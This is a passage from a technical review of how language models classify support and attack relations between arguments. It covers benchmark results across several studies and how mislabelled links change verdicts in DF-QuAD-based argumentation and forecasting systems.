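However, Mixtral's prompt for this ternary test used the 2A2S primer and no task definition, so it contained no example or explanation of "neither". The 1A1S1N primer from the main ternary test would have been the obvious choice, and Gorur and colleagues do not explain why they didn't use it. Mixtral might have scored higher with a suitable prompt.

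Gorur, Rago and Toni also do not give the share of "neither" pairs in each dataset, so readers can't compare these scores with the score from always giving the same answer. They also can't compare them with the results of the benchmark's creators, who reported macro F1. Two of the seven datasets, AAEC and CDCP, are not new evidence, because they are versions of the essays and the consumer comments in the main test.

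### Language, domain and training data

Gorur and colleagues list three limitations. All the datasets are in English, so the results may not hold in other languages. The models may also fail on kinds of text that the eleven datasets do not cover. And the team's hardware restricted them to small or quantised models.

The results on the political debates support the second concern. Even within the eleven datasets, Mixtral's binary score ranges from 58 to 93, so its average of 82 is a poor predictor of its score on a new source.

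The models may have already seen the test arguments and their labels during training. Language models learn from large amounts of web text, and Kialo, Debatepedia and Procon are public websites that show which comments are for and against a claim. Gorur and colleagues do not test for this, and it is not known how much it affected their scores.

Some indirect evidence suggests that later models can do the task without having seen the labels. The 481 European Parliament pairs that Cunningham and colleagues used had new labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still chose the right one of three labels for 74% of them. The debates date from 2006–2008, though, so the model may have seen the speeches. Cunningham and colleagues say they want a larger dataset to find out whether language models learn to mine arguments or just learn the datasets.

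### Newer models

The most direct comparison with newer models is on UKP. Pietroń and colleagues used the same corpus and three labels. About 56% of the sentences in their samples are "neither", as in the earlier test. They report accuracy, which equals micro F1 here. The scores are averages over their four zero-shot prompts.

| Model | UKP, three labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77 |
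| gpt-oss-20b | 76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (Gorur and colleagues) | 69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65 |
| Llama2-70B (Gorur and colleagues) | 56 |

The wording of the parent differs between the studies, and Pietroń and colleagues weight the eight topics equally, so gaps of a point or two mean little. But the 16-point gain from Llama2-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, which is the same size, is too large to come from these differences in method alone. GPT-5.2 scored 9 points more than Mixtral. When the answers from the four prompts were combined by vote, gpt-oss-120b reached 82% and GPT-5.2 80%. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so current models may do better.

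On Args.me, which has only two labels, GPT-5.2 was right 92% of the time. Mixtral scored a similar 90 on Debatepedia/Procon, though on different pairs. Older models may already have been close to the limit on clear arguments for or against a debate motion.

The study's accuracy figures are safer to use than its F1 scores. On Args.me, GPT-5.2 has 92% accuracy but an average F1 of 61, which is about what one would get if the average included a zero for the missing third label.

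#### What the newer models get wrong

The most common error on UKP is to label a sentence that makes no argument as supporting or opposing the topic. Pietroń and colleagues found that the direction of the error depends on the topic. On the death penalty, 43% of the three best models' errors were neutral sentences labelled as opposing it. On marijuana, the most common error was to label neutral sentences as supporting legalisation. One such sentence was about the medical use of cocaine and the cartels that control its trade.

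The test results suggest that the models decide whether one argument supports or attacks another partly from what people usually say about the topic, perhaps because of their training data. If so, the models would make an unusual debate look more typical than it is, which is a problem for anyone trying to map it.

The opposite error also occurs. One sentence reports a study in which students at schools without uniforms rated themselves more highly. The annotators read this as an argument against uniforms, but gpt-oss-120b labelled it neutral. GPT-5.2 rarely made this mistake. It had the most trouble with sentences that concede one point before making another, often joined by "but" or "although". A model can mistake the concession in such a sentence for the conclusion.

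Some of the apparent errors come from doubtful labels. Pietroń and colleagues had an annotator re-examine 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 disagreed with the original labels. The annotator considered 205 of them borderline, and sided with the model on 87 of the 442. Correcting those 87 labels would raise GPT-5.2's accuracy on the abortion sample from about 78% to 82%. The 82% is probably too high, because nobody rechecked the sentences where the model and the original label agreed, and some of those labels must be wrong too.

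Human disagreement is also high in the European Parliament data. Two expert coders gave the same label to 76.6% of the pairs, and a third resolved the rest. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this disagreement may limit how well any model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 74% does not show that it matched the experts, however. If the third coder always sided with one of the first two, those two would on average have matched the final label on about 88% of the pairs. That figure is somewhat inflated because they helped set the label, but it still leaves room for models to improve.

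#### Other datasets

Results on the other datasets are harder to compare. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-4.1 on 46 argumentation tasks, including relation tasks from the essays, Microtexts and Nixon-Kennedy datasets. Its main scores use macro F1 and average these relation tasks with others, such as splitting a document into argumentative units, so they don't show whether newer models handle the Nixon-Kennedy speeches any better.

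*The Argument is the Explanation* reports macro F1 scores on Microtexts, with unrelated pairs added to the data, of 81 for GPT-4.1 and 79 for ModernBERT, a far smaller model. Both models were fine-tuned on Microtexts, so their test was easier than Mixtral's.

Attacks in the essays remain difficult to identify. *From Argument Components to Graphs* tested Gemini 2.5 models on 2,407 pairs from 80 of the essays, with "neither" as a third label and the surrounding paragraph in the prompt. The F1 for attacks was 34 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41 with the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reached 43 when two copies of Flash argued for different labels on the uncertain pairs and Pro acted as judge. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the essays scored 17.

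These scores are no higher than Mixtral's 44, but the test was harder because the models also had to reject unrelated pairs and only 42 of the 2,407 pairs were attacks. With so few attacks, a few different answers would change the F1 by several points. The essays are therefore poorly suited to measuring progress on attacks, even though they are one of the field's most widely used datasets.

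## What the labels do inside an argumentation system

Labelled pairs become useful when a program combines them into a judgement about a claim. One wrong label can reverse that judgement. When Gorur, Rago and Toni later used Mixtral's labels in a forecasting system, the results were poor on one dataset and fairly good on another. It is unclear how much the labels affected these results.

### From labels to a graph

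A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) is a graph of arguments joined by attack and support links. Each argument has a starting score between 0 and 1, usually called its base score. Relation-based argument mining supplies the links. The program draws a support link from the child to the parent if the classifier labels the pair "support", an attack link if the label is "attack", and no link if it is "neither". The base scores have to come from elsewhere, such as a language model's rating, readers' votes or a fixed value.

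A gradual semantics is a rule for turning starting scores into final strengths. One common choice is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Rago, Toni and two colleagues published in 2016. It combines the strengths of an argument's attackers into one number, and does the same for its supporters, using this function:

F(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…(1 − *v*ₙ)

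Two supporters of strength 0.5, for example, combine to 0.75. If there are no supporters or no attackers, F is 0 for that side. Let *s* be the combined support, *a* the combined attack and *v*₀ the argument's starting score. Its final strength σ is then:

- σ = *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀)(*s* − *a*) if *s* ≥ *a*
- σ = *v*₀ − *v*₀(*a* − *s*) if *a* > *s*

Stronger support moves the argument's strength towards 1, and stronger attack moves it towards 0. The calculation starts with the arguments furthest from the claim and works inwards, because each argument's final strength is used to calculate its parent's.

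### The effect of one wrong label

Suppose a claim has a starting score of 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.8 and one attacker of strength 0.6. With the right labels, its final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.60. The table shows what happens if the classifier mislabels the supporter.

| Label given to the supporter | Combined support | Combined attack | Claim's final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
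| Support (correct) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Attack | 0 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

If the system accepts claims that score above 0.5, either leaving out the supporter or calling it an attacker reverses the verdict. Calling it an attacker lowers the score more, because the claim loses its support and also gains an attack.

Errors can do even more damage in deeper graphs, where arguments have supporters and attackers of their own. An argument counts in the claim's favour if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attack links. Mistaking support for attack, or attack for support, on a link directly to the claim therefore reverses the role of every argument that reaches the claim through that link.

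Mixtral's average scores are 0.82 in the binary task and 0.68 in the ternary task. If these were the probabilities that each label is correct, independently of the others, all five labels on a claim with five related texts would be correct about 37% of the time in the binary task (0.82⁵) and 15% in the ternary task (0.68⁵).

Errors tend to cluster, so treating them as independent is a simplification. Texts about the same claim share a topic and often a source, and some sources are much harder than others. Models also lean towards particular labels, as Mixtral did when it labelled nearly all the related Nixon-Kennedy pairs as support. All five labels will therefore be correct more often than these figures suggest, but when some are wrong, several may be wrong in the same direction and won't cancel out.

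A classification error can also leave the verdict unchanged. A claim that starts at 0.5 and has four supporters of strength 0.8 and one attacker of strength 0.6 ends at 0.70. If the classifier mistakes one supporter for an attacker, the claim ends at 0.54, which is still above 0.5.

### Writing new arguments or classifying existing texts

Some systems avoid the classification problem by having a model write the arguments. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) prompt a language model for one short argument supporting a claim and, separately, one attacking it. The prompt determines whether each argument is labelled as support or attack. The model can still write a poor argument, or one that doesn't support or attack the claim as requested. The system therefore uses another prompt to rate how compelling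 a case each argument makes for or against the claim, and this rating becomes the argument's starting score. An argument that doesn't do what was requested should get a low score and have little effect.

The smallest version of the graph has the claim, one supporter and one attacker. A larger version adds a supporter and an attacker for each of those two, making seven arguments in all. The system classifies a claim as true if its final strength is above 0.5.

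Freedman and colleagues tested this on three sets of 500 claims, covering common misconceptions, general reasoning and medicine. When the system used Mixtral with the smallest graph and took Mixtral's own estimate of each claim as the starting score, its accuracy was 81%, 68% and 61%, compared with 76%, 64% and 61% when Mixtral reasoned step by step. With a fixed starting score of 0.5, the system's accuracy fell to 72%, 62% and 59%, so part of its success comes from Mixtral's initial estimate.

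A system that starts from existing texts has to classify them. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) does this for fact-checking. It retrieves five or ten passages about a claim and uses a language model to classify each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. It removes the irrelevant passages, then uses the model to identify which of the remaining ones support or contradict each other. Every argument starts with a strength of 0.5, and a gradual semantics called quadratic energy determines the verdict. If no relevant passage remains, the system uses the model's own answer.

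With GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages, ArgRAG judged 90% of the health claims in the PubHealth dataset correctly. The same model scored 84% without passages and 67% when it simply read the passages before answering. On RAGuard, a set of political claims with misleading evidence, ArgRAG scored 80% and both alternatives scored about 72%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gain over using no passages was smaller, about one point on PubHealth and four on RAGuard. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the labels, but they show that a system that classifies existing texts can reach good verdicts.

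In *Predicting Human Judgement in Online Debates with Argumentation*, Oluokun, Paulino-Passos and colleagues applied Gorur, Rago and Toni's few-shot method, with Mistral-7B, to 823 threads from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The root claim is that the poster was not at fault. The original post supports this claim, and each comment can support or attack the post or comment above it. If the model labels a comment "neither", the program drops it and all its replies, so one error can remove a whole branch of the discussion.

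The best versions reached an F1 of about 83. Their precision and recall imply that they judged about 81% of the 165 test threads correctly, while always answering "at fault" would have been right for 52%. This is a good result for imperfect labels. However, the correct verdict for each thread was the one in its most upvoted comment, which would normally be among the arguments in the graph. Predicting an event from news reports is harder because the answer may not be in any of the texts.

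### The forecasting test

In *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (2026), Gorur, Rago and Toni used their own method to judge claims about future events, such as inflation rising by a certain date. Of these claims, 2,923 came from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (GJOpen) and 388 from a similar site, Metaculus.

For each claim, the team retrieved the abstracts of the five most relevant *New York Times* articles and the five most relevant *Guardian* articles published before the question closed. The "RbAM agent" then used Mixtral and the few-shot prompt to label each abstract as supporting the claim, attacking it or doing neither. The supporting and attacking abstracts became arguments in a graph with a single layer below the claim.

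The team compared this agent with argumentative language models of the kind Freedman and colleagues designed. Some wrote their arguments from the model's own knowledge, and others had the retrieved abstracts in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for one-layer graphs. "Fixed" means the claim started at 0.5, and "estimated" means a model set the claim's starting score.

| Agent | GJOpen, fixed | GJOpen, estimated | Metaculus, fixed | Metaculus, estimated |
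|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbAM agent, *New York Times* | 43 | 29 | 69 | 79 |
| RbAM agent, *Guardian* | 49 | 36 | 63 | 78 |
| Mixtral writes arguments, no articles | 67 | 70 | 66 | 74 |
| Mixtral writes arguments, *New York Times* | 61 | 71 | 71 | 78 |
| Mixtral writes arguments, *Guardian* | 61 | 72 | 69 | 73 |
| Best argument-writing agent (six models) | 79 | 77 | 81 | 80 |

The RbAM agent was wrong more often than it was right on GJOpen. On Metaculus with estimated scores, it did at least as well as the agents in which Mixtral wrote the arguments. But each Metaculus score is based on only 388 claims and has a sampling error of about four points either way, so the RbAM agent's small lead is weak evidence that it performs better.

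Gorur and colleagues left the RbAM agent out of their combined system, which merges the graphs from several agents, because they considered its accuracy very low. That is a fair description of the GJOpen results but not the Metaculus ones. Including the agent could also cause a technical problem, because the merging method assumes that no two graphs give the same pair opposite labels. Two classifiers that disagreed about the same article would break this assumption.

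The Metaculus scores may be less impressive than they look. Six of the argument-writing agents in this test scored exactly 81% with a fixed starting score, which could happen if they gave the same answer to nearly every claim. The published paper does not give the share of claims that came true, so readers cannot compare the scores with what always answering "false" would score.

#### Why did the agent fail on GJOpen?

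Gorur and colleagues attribute the problem to the abstracts' very small starting scores. A news abstract usually reports an event without arguing for anything, so a model asked to rate it as an argument may give it a score near zero. They present this as a possible cause in the published paper but as fact in the extended version. They suggest having another model extract or write a proper argument from each abstract.

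Small scores would explain why the articles had little effect when the claim's starting score was estimated. For example, a claim that starts at 0.7 and has five attackers of strength 0.05 ends at 0.54, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the system would still classify it as true. The accuracy of 29% would then mostly reflect poor initial estimates of the claims rather than the labels.

In the fixed-score version, a claim starts at exactly 0.5, and one supporter of strength 0.02 is enough to raise it to 0.51. Even tiny scores can decide the verdict, and a wrong label can reverse it, so small scores alone don't explain why accuracy was also below 50% here.

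The agent may have called too many claims true. GJOpen includes multiple-choice questions, which usually have several wrong answers for each right one, so most of its claims may be false. If Mixtral labelled too many abstracts as support, as it did with the Nixon-Kennedy texts, it would have pushed many false claims above 0.5. This is a guess, because the paper does not report how often the agent used each label.

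The test cannot show how accurate the labels were, because a wrong verdict can have several causes. The search may have found nothing relevant, in which case "neither" is the right label for every abstract and the claim keeps its starting score. The labels may be wrong, or they may be right but the scores too low to change the verdict. The agents that wrote arguments from the same abstracts did much better on GJOpen, but this doesn't rule out poor retrieval, because they could rely on what the model had learned in training.

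People could label a sample of the claims and abstracts to measure Mixtral's accuracy directly. The team could also rerun the agent with a starting score of 0.5 for every abstract, since Zhu and colleagues found that this worked better in ArgRAG than basing the scores on the search engine's ratings.

### Reducing the damage from wrong labels

#### Removing irrelevant texts first

The ternary results suggest that much of the difficulty is in deciding whether two texts are related. A system could filter out unrelated pairs first, then use the binary task for the rest. When "neither" was not an option, Mixtral correctly labelled about 77% of the support and attack pairs in the four ternary datasets. If that held after filtering, a filter that correctly classified more than about 75% of both related and unrelated pairs would beat Mixtral's ternary score of 68. That seems achievable, but none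 of these studies tests this two-step approach.

ArgRAG's results suggest that removing irrelevant passages works better than telling a model to ignore them. With GPT-4o-mini and ten PubHealth passages, accuracy was 72% when the model read the passages and 71% when it was also instructed to ignore irrelevant ones. ArgRAG, which removed them, scored 86%. ArgRAG also differs from those setups in other ways, so filtering may account for only part of the gain.

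A filter should test whether a text is relevant to the claim. A filter that tested whether the text looks like an argument would discard texts like Carstens and Toni's sentence about Nigel Farage.

#### Using the model's confidence

Gorur and colleagues' classifier gives every link the same weight, whatever probability the model assigned to the label. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, use the probabilities that a language model assigns to "attack", "support" and "unrelated". They subtract the other two probabilities from that of attack or support. If the result exceeds a chosen threshold, the program adds the link with that result as its weight.

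Because the three probabilities add up to 1, the weight equals 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of the chosen relation. A support label with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with a probability of 0.6 gets 0.2. If the probability is 0.5 or below, there is no link, even if support is the most likely label. The program multiplies each argument's strength by the weight of its link before combining it with the others.

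Alfano and colleagues use this with quadratic energy, but it can also be applied to DF-QuAD. In the earlier example, suppose the model correctly labels the attacker with a probability of 0.9 but labels the supporter as an attacker with a probability of 0.6. Their effective strengths are then 0.48 and 0.16, and the claim falls to 0.22 instead of 0.04. Most of that fall comes from the real attacker, which would lower the claim to 0.26 by itself.

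This only helps if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. A model that confidently mistakes neutral sentences for support would still produce strong, wrong links. Alfano and colleagues call their method a simple heuristic, not a final solution.

#### Letting people correct links

A graph lets people see and challenge the arguments that led to a verdict. Freedman and colleagues proved that under DF-QuAD, raising the starting score of an argument in the claim's favour never lowers the claim's final strength. But this guarantee depends on correct labels. If a supporting argument is mislabelled as an attack, a user who raises its score because it is a good argument may lower the claim's final strength.

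In ArgRAG, users can change a link from attack to support or remove it. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web tool in which users can change starting scores and add arguments, but it does not list changing a link's label as a feature. Leaving that feature out makes sense for a tool whose model writes arguments on request, but it would be awkward in a system that classifies existing texts. In the earlier example, a user who noticed the mislabelled supporter could lower its score to zero, but this would raise the claim's score only from 0.04 to 0.20. To get it back to 0.60, the user would have to add the same text again as a supporter.

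Checking every link is also a lot of work. At ArgLLM-App's largest setting, each argument has four supporters and four attackers, so a two-layer graph has 72 links. Label probabilities could help too, by letting a system show people the least certain links first.
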